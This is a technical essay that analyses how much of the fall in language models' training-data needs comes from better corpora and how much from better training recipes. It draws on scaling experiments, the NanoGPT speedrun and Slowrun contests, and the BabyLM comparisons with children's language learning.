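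Surprisingly, the Pile scored lower than OpenWebText, although it is a later corpus that combines web text with academic papers, code, books and other sources. A plausible explanation is that a very small model that trains largely on code and papers learns less of the everyday knowledge and common sense that OLMES mostly tests. DataComp-LM similarly found that scores fell when its team mixed traditional high-quality sources into an already well-filtered corpus. The Pile's lower scores therefore don't mean that its text is worse in general. The 12x also depends on the starting point, since a series that began with the Pile would have found a larger gain from data.

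The choice of tests probably favours data over recipes. *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, a forum comment on a different experiment, points out that better data seems more likely to improve scores on practical tasks than loss on a held-out part of a pretraining corpus. UltraFineWeb's classifier, for example, learned from which text improved models' performance. If that performance was measured on tasks like multiple-choice question answering, some of the 12x comes from training on the test task. Giving the models equal practice before testing them would have been one way to find out how much, but Patel and Han didn't do this.

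One reader of the article objected that Patel and Han should have used perplexity. For corpora that differ this much, perplexity would depend heavily on the held-out text, as it did when duplicates in C4 made cleaner training text look worse. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity also changes with the tokenizer, a problem Patel and Han avoid by using a shared one. They could have relied less on any one text by reporting loss on several texts that none of the corpora contain. If data kept its lead on most of those texts, that lead would be less likely to come from training on the test task. No full replication of the grid seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

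### Small models and strict filters

Ai2 trained OLMo 2 itself in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 5 trillion tokens. The larger version took up to 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about 39,000 times the grid's largest compute budget. The largest current training runs use roughly a thousand times as many operations as the larger OLMo 2 model.

Patel and Han suspect that curation matters less at those sizes because a large model can absorb junk and still learn the useful parts of the corpus, while in a small model the junk takes up scarce capacity. They also note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, which would take dozens of epochs on a strictly filtered corpus.

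They cite Mohri and colleagues for the harm from strict filtering, and those experiments do show an effect of model size. For a model with 15 million parameters, raw web text showed no sign of ever overtaking four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens. Larger models eventually did better on the raw text, and the crossover came earlier in training as the models grew. But those runs made many passes over a tiny pool of text, so they are better evidence about the effects of data scarcity than about how much low-quality text a model can tolerate.

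In the DataComp-LM results, by contrast, the compute saved by better data seemed to grow with model size, but text never became scarce. Together, the two experiments suggest that curation keeps its value in larger models as long as good text is plentiful, and that a shortage of text is more likely to reduce the 12x than model size alone.

### Recipes that make large runs possible

Patel and Han themselves raise a more basic objection to ranking data above recipes. They think it would probably be a mistake to conclude that model research mattered less, because its main contribution may not have been compute efficiency. As models, contexts and clusters grow, gradients (the signals that tell the optimiser how to adjust the parameters) explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes impractically slow. Much of the research on recipes has raised the scale at which these problems occur.

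A compute multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ operations can't capture this. At that budget, a new recipe may look only slightly better than an old one. But if the old recipe breaks down at 10²⁴, no finite amount of compute lets it match the new recipe's result, so the multiplier is undefined at that scale. Counting operations also misses the benefit of FlashAttention, one of Patel and Han's examples. It saves time and money by letting chips carry out a computationally demanding part of the transformer's calculation faster and with less memory.

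Beren Millidge, who had argued in 2025 that data drives most of the progress, makes a compatible point in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026). He observes that making a model bigger is trivial to try on a small scale, yet researchers took a long time to discover how well scaling works. He thinks this is because scaling works well only with very careful engineering. This is consistent with his earlier view, since a recipe can be indispensable for a large run and still give only a modest saving in a small one.

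Some recipe changes also save more compute as budgets grow. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In his made-up numbers, it saves 1.1x at 10²⁰ operations and 4x at 10²⁵. One such change would raise the recipe multiplier from 3.7x to about 13x, slightly more than the corpora's 12x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of these changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, the grid's recipe multiplier is probably too low for large runs.

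The recipes also stop with OLMo 2, so they leave out Muon, a newer optimiser. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, another forum comment, estimates that Muon alone is worth about 2x. Adding 2x to the recipe side would reduce data's share of the summed doublings from 66% to 55% if corpora had stayed the same, but they have changed too.

But larger corpora make large runs possible too, and the grid doesn't measure that benefit either. At 20 tokens per parameter, even its largest run needs only 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the oldest corpus never runs short. A run of 5 trillion tokens would have to repeat OpenWebText more than 500 times. The formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* implies that its 9 billion tokens, however often they are repeated, are worth at most about 144 billion fresh ones. Developers couldn't have trained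 anything like OLMo 2 on it with any recipe. The grid's small scale therefore hides part of what both recipes and corpora contribute, and it isn't obvious which is underestimated more.

### Synthetic text and progress since 2025

Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a corpus without hurting performance, although they assume that the large developers use it widely. This matters because, if most of the gain came from selecting better parts of a fixed web, further gains must eventually run out unless synthetic text can supply them. They say they have no particular reason to expect progress to stall. They also mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on training data, since much of it consists of training models on different data and keeping whatever scores best.

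Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that pretraining progress has sped up since the period the grid covers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed held-out text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement.

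Even if the acceleration is real, we can't tell how much of it came from data and how much from recipes, because OpenAI published one score per model and none for one model's recipe trained on another's corpus. A company that has kept its old recipes and corpora could repeat Patel and Han's experiment at a much larger scale and test the models on text that none of the corpora contain.

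## Experiments that hold the corpus fixed and improve only the algorithm

In Patel and Han's grid, newer recipes cut the compute needed by 3.7x over six years, but every recipe was a version of the transformer and every run was small. Gundlach and colleagues started from an older architecture and looked at how the gains change with scale. They trained all their models on the same corpus, C4, with the same tokenizer, so better text can't explain any difference between them. Some summaries of their work quote totals from an earlier version that the latest revision has replaced.

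### Small changes that overlap

They first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part with an alternative, usually an older one, and leaving the rest unchanged. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
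| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05x |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens, and the activation function is the nonlinear step within a layer.

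These gains don't multiply. If they did, reverting four components at once (normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule) would have raised the compute needed by 3.55x, but it raised it by only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Reverting components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes.

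The total gain over an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, was 7.9x at this loss, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. Both combined figures come from lines fitted through many runs. Individual training curves give 5.9x for the whole change from LSTM to modern transformer and 2.7x for the four components.

Either way, the gain is under tenfold, while Ho et al.'s trend, fitted to historical perplexity scores, implies 22,000x over roughly the same period.

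### Two lines with different slopes

Most of the difference may come from scale. When reducible loss is plotted against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, each architecture's results lie close to a straight line sloping downwards. (Reducible loss is the loss minus the part that no model can remove, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9.) The horizontal distance between two lines is the compute multiplier. It is the same at every budget if the lines are parallel, but if the newer architecture's line is steeper, it keeps growing as budgets rise, even if nobody invents anything new.

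The modern and 2017-style transformers had nearly parallel lines, but the LSTM's line was clearly flatter. Each tenfold increase in compute cut reducible loss by about 19% for the 2017-style transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The published fits give these approximate multipliers:

| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14x |
| 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 60x |
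| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280x |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300x |

Only the first row is close to the budgets the researchers tested. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The 2023 estimate assumes a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. It attributes 352x to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7x to a better balance between parameters and training tokens, and 2.6x to smaller changes, including mixture of experts, whose effect is estimated from other studies. These factors multiply to about 3,360x, and the first two account for 88% of that total on a log scale.

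The 3.7x figure comes from a calculation, not training runs. The calculation compares the model sizes recommended by Kaplan and colleagues with those recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues, and assumes that developers switched from one rule to the other. Like Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, the 3.7x is a gain in compute efficiency that requires more text. With the calculation's constants, a developer following the older rule would use 1.3 × 10²² operations to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on about 43 billion tokens. Following the newer rule would achieve the same loss with 3.7x less compute but require about 180 billion tokens, four times as many.

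The change of architecture reduced the amount of training text needed. If the LSTM and the rebalanced transformer use the same number of tokens per parameter, a 1,300x compute multiplier corresponds to a token multiplier of about 36x.

Scale dependence could also explain part of the historical trend. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1x a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, trained with the same recipe on larger and larger budgets, would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series would show no progress relative to a modern transformer without mixture of experts, because its multiplier would stay at 2x. If a regression attributes unexplained gains to the date, its estimate of algorithmic progress can therefore include the effects of growing budgets, as well as those of better training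 text.

### The remaining 6.5x

The reconstructed 3,360x falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. The experiments left out better data and don't show that it caused the gap. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible cause, alongside better tokenizers, many small innovations, and error in their own slopes.

Slope error alone could account for the whole gap. The extrapolation from the largest runs to the 2023 budget covers a factor of about 65,000. When the researchers made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The upper end exceeds the 22,000x estimate, which is itself a rough extrapolation. The LSTM line is probably the less reliable of the two, because few people have studied how to scale LSTMs and better settings might have made it steeper.

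If both totals are nevertheless right and data explains the whole gap between them, data would account for about 19% of the improvement on a log scale, far below its share in Patel and Han's grid. The two results could still be compatible, because the grid begins in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, and continues to 2025, when corpora were much better. Both studies find only modest gains from recipe changes to transformers at small scale.

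### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, also keeps the corpus fixed. Keller Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* defines the task as training a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out FineWeb text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Entrants can change the recipe but must use FineWeb, whereas the related NanoChat contest allows other corpora.

The target comes from llm.c, a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports 9.89 billion tokens of training text for this run, which took 45 minutes on the contest's hardware. By March 2026, contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31x.

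Some of the speedup comes from faster software rather than from learning from less text. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, the developer flukeskywalker points out that the record history mixes changes to the network with upgrades to PyTorch, the software that runs the training. An upgrade can let the chips process each token faster without reducing the number of tokens the model needs.

The fall in tokens is less certain than the fall in time. In June 2026, the contest's setup instructions were to download eight files of FineWeb, of 100 million tokens each. If a record run doesn't repeat text, it uses at most 800 million tokens, at least 12x fewer than llm.c. Faster processing would then account for at most about 2.5x of the speedup, and most of the gain on a log scale would have come from needing less text.

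The 12x figure somewhat overstates how much the newer recipes improved. llm.c trained its model on about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual ratio. By that point extra text lowers the loss slowly, so even a modest improvement in the recipe can remove the need for a large share of the tokens. The contest's current wording also doesn't fix the number of parameters, so an entrant could save tokens by using a larger model.

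In another respect, the contest understates the data efficiency that is possible, because entrants try to shorten the run, even if that takes more text. The optimiser adjusts the parameters once per batch of tokens. Large batches keep the chips busy, but varunneal explains in an account of recent speedrun techniques that smaller batches make better use of each token.

A newer track of the contest fixes the model, architecture and data, according to the rules described by Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run coding agents on the track. Entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and the initial parameter values. The winner is the entrant who reaches the target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes, and a result must be better than chance variation between runs could explain.

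*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives AI agents a version of this task in which the batch size is fixed too. Each step uses the same number of tokens, so cutting the number of steps cuts the training text by the same proportion. The starting recipe, which uses the Muon optimiser for most of the network, needs 3,325 steps. An optimiser that needed 3,000 would have a token multiplier of 1.11x.

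### More learning from 200 million tokens

In the speedrun, text is plentiful and time is scarce. Kim and colleagues reversed this by giving every recipe the same 200 million tokens of filtered web text from DataComp-LM and as much compute as it could use.

Their baseline was already stronger than a single pass over the text. They tuned the number of epochs and the model size, reaching a best loss of about 3.75 on held-out text. Increasing either too far raised the loss because the models overfitted, learning details of the training text that don't help on new text.

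The first improvement was very strong weight decay, a form of regularisation that discourages a model from fitting such details. The loss then kept falling as models grew, up to the largest they trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They estimated from a curve fitted to the results that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

Next they built ensembles by training several models from different random starting points, with the text in different orders, and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for one infinitely large model. One proposed reason is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in the text, while separately trained models find different ones. The best settings for an ensemble used about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as those for a single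 model, so each member overfitted more, but the average still improved.

To turn losses into token multipliers, the researchers also trained the baseline on up to 1.6 billion tokens and used the resulting curve to estimate how many tokens the baseline would need to match each recipe's loss.

| Recipe | Largest setup trained | Estimated limit with infinite compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09x | 2.29x |
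| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75x | 5.17x |

The 5.17x in the abstract is extrapolated twice, first to the loss of infinitely many models at each size, and then to the limit of those losses as model size also goes to infinity. The 3.75x comes from five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each, so it is the better figure to quote as a measured result.

Training those five models for about 16 epochs each takes roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, more than half the compute needed to train one model of that size on the usual 28 billion fresh tokens. A developer with 28 billion good tokens available would not choose the ensemble.

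An ensemble also takes more compute to run than a single model, since every member must process the input. Distillation removes most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way. Unlike GPT-3.5, which generated phi-1's exercises, the ensemble was trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so the gain still counts as algorithmic.

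The gains also appeared on three benchmarks of science and everyday knowledge, where the best ensemble's accuracy was on average 9% higher than the best unregularised model's. The team chose its recipes by loss and didn't look at benchmark scores until the end of the project, so it can't have tuned the recipes to those tests.

Kim and colleagues found a similar multiplier at the four corpus sizes they tried, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves imply that it would persist with more text, though they expect the fits to be noisy. If the curves are right, this is an important difference from strict filtering, which becomes less valuable in long runs.

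Kim and colleagues report a much larger multiplier, 17.5x, for continuing to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on 73 billion. But they tuned the settings for their own runs, while the 73-billion-token run used another team's published settings. With 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Part of the 17.5x therefore comes from ordinary tuning, which might also have helped the longer run.

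### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs started a contest to train language models on a fixed amount of data. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) gives each entrant 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss on held-out FineWeb text wins. Three tracks limit the training time on a machine with eight H100 chips. The fourth is nominally unlimited but has a practical cap of 64 chips for seven days.

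| Track | First entry | Record in a May 2026 copy of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.428 | 3.332 |
| 1 hour | 3.402 | 3.195 |
| 2 hours | 3.203 | 3.144 |
| Unlimited | 3.402 | 3.001 |

The starting recipe for the one-hour track follows Kim and colleagues. It uses the Muon optimiser, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Averaging eight such models lowered the unlimited track's loss to 3.264. Later entries trained each model partly to imitate the one before it, passed text through some layers several times, and used more models. The entry that set the record loss of 3.001 took 68 hours on 32 chips.

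In March, Q Labs announced a token multiplier of 10x. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Q Labs, report what appears to be the lowest published loss, 2.987, in their June paper *q0*. They estimate the method's token multiplier at 12.9x. They build an ensemble by saving many models from a few long runs, because training every member from scratch is wasteful. Every two epochs, the learning rate falls to a low value and they save a copy. The rate then jumps back up, which pushes the model towards a different solution. After a warm-up, each new copy also learns from the previous one's predictions. At the end, they choose how much weight each copy gets in the average.

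With 256 epochs in total, this method produced 128 copies and a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. The lowest loss, 2.987, took 960 epochs and about 10²¹ training operations. An ordinary single-pass model trained on 1.29 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10¹⁷, some 2,000 times fewer. The 2.987 result also requires running 128 models for every prediction.

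The Slowrun's 12.9x and Kim and colleagues' 5.17x are measured against different baselines, so they don't show that methods became more than twice as good in nine months. The Slowrun's reference recipe reads its text once, while Kim and colleagues' baseline repeats its text as often as is useful. By the formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, four epochs alone are worth about 3.7 times as much fresh text as one, which is about half of the 12.9x on a log scale.

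A smaller problem is that Mandal and colleagues used more text than the 100 million tokens. They fit the weights for their 128 copies on held-out text that none of the models trained on, though choosing 128 numbers can't teach the models much about language.

Their 16x multiplier, based on average accuracy on three benchmarks, is much less certain. On ARC-Easy, the 256-epoch version scored 48.7% and the separately trained ensemble scored 47.8%. The difference is smaller than one standard error, but it changes the token multiplier from 7.9x to 12.7x.

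### Tuning to one corpus

The Slowrun and the experiments by Kim and colleagues are the cleanest available measures of algorithmic data efficiency. The speedrun's fixed-batch optimiser task is just as clean, but it measures only the optimiser's contribution. The training text stays the same in all three, so neither better curation nor a corpus closer to the test can produce the gain. A recipe may still work partly because it suits the corpus on which its developers tuned it.

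In one NanoGPT speedrun record, a training step contained 262,144 tokens. A single FineWeb page can have up to 70,000, so one page could supply about a quarter of a step's training data. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants now give each chip only the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents per step, a limit that one of them found by tuning. The best limit would probably be different for a corpus of books. Dropping the later parts of long pages is also close to curation, even though the corpus hasn't changed.

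Repeated testing on the same held-out text adds another bias. Some successive Slowrun records differ by only 0.002 or 0.003 in loss, so a few changes may have won because they happened to suit that text. This can't explain the whole improvement of 0.4 in the unlimited track, and the organisers plan to change the held-out text over time. Testing on a new sample of FineWeb would reveal such changes, but it wouldn't reveal whether a recipe is especially suited to FineWeb's mix of pages, because the new sample would have the same mix.

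The effect of a training recipe can also depend on the corpus, as the effect of the learning rate may have depended on the quality classifier in DataComp-LM. So a token multiplier measured on one corpus may be too high or too low for another.

Some evidence suggests that the main techniques are more general. Strong weight decay and ensembles worked on both DataComp-LM's text and FineWeb, and developers of much larger models have adopted Muon. But both corpora are filtered English web pages. A stronger test would be to train models with the Slowrun's reference and record recipes on books or code, without retuning either recipe, and see whether the token multiplier stays near 13x.

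## Comparing machines with human learners

Each NanoGPT Slowrun entrant gets 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. A child in a talkative home hears roughly that many words by the age of six, and can hold a conversation by then. Most language models train on thousands of times more. Falling data needs are a sign that machines are catching up with people only to the extent that the fall comes from better learning methods rather than better training text.

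### How much language people take in

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the developmental psychologist Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound of about 1 million words a month on the speech around a child. Where children hear little speech, the figure is closer to 100,000. A keen reader adds about 10 million words a year. The totals below come from the formulas in the code for Frank's graph, which he posted as *Figure from Frank (2024)* (mcfrank, 2024). The last column compares them with the 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, that Llama 3 8B was trained on.

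| Age | Words, lower bound | Words, upper bound | Llama 3 8B's words per human word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 60 million | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| 13 | 16 million | 260 million | 43,000 to 720,000 |
| 20 | 24 million | 435 million | 26,000 to 470,000 |

A common round estimate is that people encounter 100 million words by adolescence, which makes the ratio about 100,000. BabyLM is a yearly contest in training models on at most that much text, and its website gives a ratio of well over 10,000 for Chinchilla. That figure treats Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens as words, but converting the tokens to words still gives a ratio of about 10,000.

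The ratio has been growing. Frank lists 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, a thirtieth of Llama 3 8B's total. Models need fewer tokens each year to reach a given score, but developers have kept adding text to reach higher scores.

### What the ratio leaves out

The figure of 100,000 compares only how much text the learners took in, while a token multiplier compares learners at the same score on the same test. Llama 3 8B correctly answers about two thirds of the exam questions in MMLU, which few 13-year-olds could do. But a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank points out that researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support.

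On some tests, the gap nearly disappears. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports 86% for the best model trained on 100 million words, compared with roughly 90% for individual adults. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on the same amount of text do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which means that nearly all of the larger model's text was unnecessary for this test.

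The gap is wider for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that a mechanism it requires forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 20 to 40 times as much language as 100 million words. A model that has formed the mechanism could still be less flexible than a child, so the full gap may be larger.

Some differences between models and human learners may not be about the quantity of text. In one set of experiments that Bazin and colleagues review, small models did hardly better than chance on items about how English forms questions, whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million. If more text isn't helping, it makes little sense to ask how many times more text such a model needs than a person.

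Children also learn from more than words. They hear "cup" while holding one, and can ask for the cup and see what happens. In a framework described by Technology Networks, the psycholinguist Caroline Rowland and her collaborators attribute children's advantage over machines largely to this mixture of senses and active engagement. Frank lists evolution as another possible explanation. Infants may start with some knowledge of objects and other people, or with brain wiring that helps them acquire it quickly.

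Humans' evolved structure would correspond to part of a model's training recipe, while the sights, sounds and conversation they learn from would be closer to its corpus. So the ratio of 100,000 combines a difference between learners with a difference in their data, just as the historical trend does.

Attempts to give small models some of these advantages have had little success so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the text-only entries. These results are weak evidence against the importance of senses and interaction for children, because captioned pictures and automatic feedback are poor substitutes for what children see, hear and do with other people.

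### Training on a child's word budget

BabyLM has run every year since 2023, with one track limited to 10 million words and another to 100 million. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) fixed the training text for both tracks and allowed a free choice only in a third. From the second round, announced in *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), entrants could build their own corpora within the word limits, so winning entries since then may have scored well because their training text was better.

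These entries won on language tasks in the first three rounds:

| Round | Entry | Change to the recipe | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | Each layer combines the outputs of all earlier layers | Official corpus |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | Predicts hidden words as well as next words | One third each official corpus, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia |
| 2025, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Hides the words that the model finds hardest to predict | No speech to children |
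| 2025, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | Learns to fill in text with varying amounts hidden | Official corpus |

ELC-BERT's result is the easiest to interpret. With 10 million words, it scored 80% on BLiMP, while a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words of a later version of the official corpus scored 75%. This is a token multiplier of more than ten, and differences in the text probably explain little of it. However, the first round had no limit on epochs. ELC-BERT also predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, which works well on such tests but isn't how people hear speech. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that models of this general type also won all three tracks of a separate contest for Chinese.

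GPT-BERT is harder to interpret because two thirds of its text came from outside the official corpus, including Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. Fortunately, the organisers later retrained three versions of it on the official corpus alone, as baselines for 2025, and trained a plain GPT-2 on the same text. Scoring each GPT-BERT version in two ways gave these averages on language tasks:

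| Training text | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT, six scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 49.1 | 54.0 to 57.3 |
| 100 million words | 55.4 | 57.8 to 63.0 |

The GPT-BERT recipe clearly helps even when the training text stays the same. It is less clear how much of its lead over the GPT-2 baseline comes from its training objective, because the two recipes also differ in architecture and learning rate, and the organisers call the baseline naive.

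In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues limited entries to the equivalent of ten epochs, partly because extra epochs had raised scores the year before. They concluded that changes to architecture and training objective or procedure worked best. Curriculum learning, which presents the text in a chosen order, was the most popular approach but was less effective. The winning entries hardly improved on GPT-BERT. The winner at 10 million words scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline, and the winner at 100 million scored 58.4, below five of the six GPT-BERT scores. GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 is therefore stronger evidence for the recipe than the results of the 2025 winners.

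### What changed in 2026

The 2026 rules allow entrants to use approved outside models to write training text or give feedback. Text from an outside model counts towards the word limit, but the model's own training data doesn't, unless an entrant trains directly on the model's output probabilities. A 100-million-word entry can therefore benefit from a model trained on trillions of words, as phi-1 benefited from GPT-3.5.

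The new multilingual track, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese, shows how much this can matter. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that ranked first when it was submitted. Many examples in the official corpus are as short as "Right.", so Edman and Fraser first joined neighbouring snippets into passages of 512 words, a step called packing. A Qwen model then shortened the English passages, removing fillers such as "you know", and translated them into Dutch and Chinese. Finally, they used a larger model that reads individual characters.

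| Step | Average score |
|---|---|
| Their starting model | 39.5 |
| Packing | 45.8 |
| Shortening and translation | 48.5 |
| Larger model | 49.3 |
| Individual characters | 50.2 |

Edman and Fraser attribute about 9 of their 11 points over the official baseline to preprocessing, but 6.3 of those points come from packing, which doesn't change any words. If packing counts as part of the training recipe rather than the data, the recipe contributed 8.0 points of the improvement over their starting model and changes to the text contributed only 2.7.

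The gain also depends on the type of test. Averaged over the three languages, preprocessing raised scores after fine-tuning from 27.2 to 42.8, while scores without fine-tuning fell from 56.5 to 56.1. Preprocessing seems to have made the models easier to adapt to new tasks without improving what they could do before fine-tuning.

In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report an overall score of 42.25 in the 10-million-word track, the highest on the public leaderboard of 8 September. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. Their automated research system first added compact restatements of the training text, then hid more of the nearby clues and chose which words the model had to predict. The later changes worked better than ordinary further training from the same starting model, but raised the score by only 0.23 over the team's previous entry. The leaderboard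 ranking is separate from the contest's awards.

An entry built around a new form of attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) had mixed results. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a BLiMP score of 72.3% after training on 10 million words, compared with 65.2% for the GPT-2 baseline. But the model's overall average was less than a point above the baseline's, and it ranked 53rd out of 127.

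Over the contest's four rounds, changes to the training recipe have raised scores with the training text held fixed, most clearly on grammar. The contest results can't be used to reliably separate the effect of the recipe from that of the text in later entries, because most of those entries changed both and few teams tested the changes separately.

### Is speech to children better training text?

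If children learn from unusually good material, models trained on that material should need less of it. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) describes some early evidence for this from the 2021 BabyBERTa experiments, which suggested that models learn grammar better from speech to children than from Wikipedia. But those experiments compared conversation with formal writing. A fairer test would compare speech to children with conversation between adults.

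In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained two kinds of model on 29 million words of speech to children, and also on film subtitles, Wikipedia, synthetic conversations and the mixed BabyLM corpus. Speech to children had no special advantage. Presenting it in order of the children's ages made no difference, although the order of sentences within a conversation did. The researchers conclude that children probably learn from less data because they have a better learning algorithm rather than better data.

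Later results are mixed. Bazin and colleagues cite work by Padovani and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or of Wikipedia. They also cite a 2026 experiment by the developers of PoSH-Bench, a test of rare constructions, in which models trained on mostly transcribed speech did better than models trained on Wikipedia. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), the best model trained only on dialogue scored 56% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, and the baseline scored 72%.

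The disagreement arises partly because which text is "better" depends on the test. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained matched models on equal numbers of words from the BabyLM corpus and the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The models trained on BabyLM scored higher in all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, a grammar test. Those trained on the encyclopaedia scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons on entity tracking, which tests whether a model can tell what a box contains after a series of moves. Among the main models trained on 10 million words, those trained on BabyLM scored 7.6 points higher on grammar and 19.6 points lower on entity tracking.

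The BabyLM text gave 1.37 times as many tokens for the same number of words, but the contrast remained when Vaira and colleagues equalised the training. They used only two random seeds, and the size of the difference in tracking varied widely between runs. Less than a third of their BabyLM text also came from conversations with children. The result is therefore better evidence against ranking corpora on a single scale than for or against training on speech to children.

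Feng and colleagues' experiment supplies one of the combinations that a simple comparison of children with models lacks:

| | Children's language input | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| **Child** | Fluent after tens of millions of words | Nobody can test this |
| **Language model** | No special benefit found | Ordinary pretraining |

Training a model on transcripts of children's input instead of web text or Wikipedia doesn't make it learn like a child, so the words alone can't explain much of the gap. This supports their conclusion about the learner, with two reservations. First, transcripts omit tone of voice, gestures and whatever the speakers were looking at. Second, the material may suit children because of how they learn, in which case part of the advantage comes from the match between learner and input. Measuring that part would require the missing fourth combination, children learning from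 web text or Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues leave open a similar possibility, that children respond to features of their input that language models can't detect.

### Does the trend show machines catching up?

The argument for treating curation as a confound in comparisons with people has three premises:

1. Models need fewer training tokens than they used to for a given test score.
2. This shows machines approaching human learning only to the extent that the learner improved.
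3. Part of the fall came from better corpora.

If all three are true, the trend overstates how fast machines are approaching human learning.

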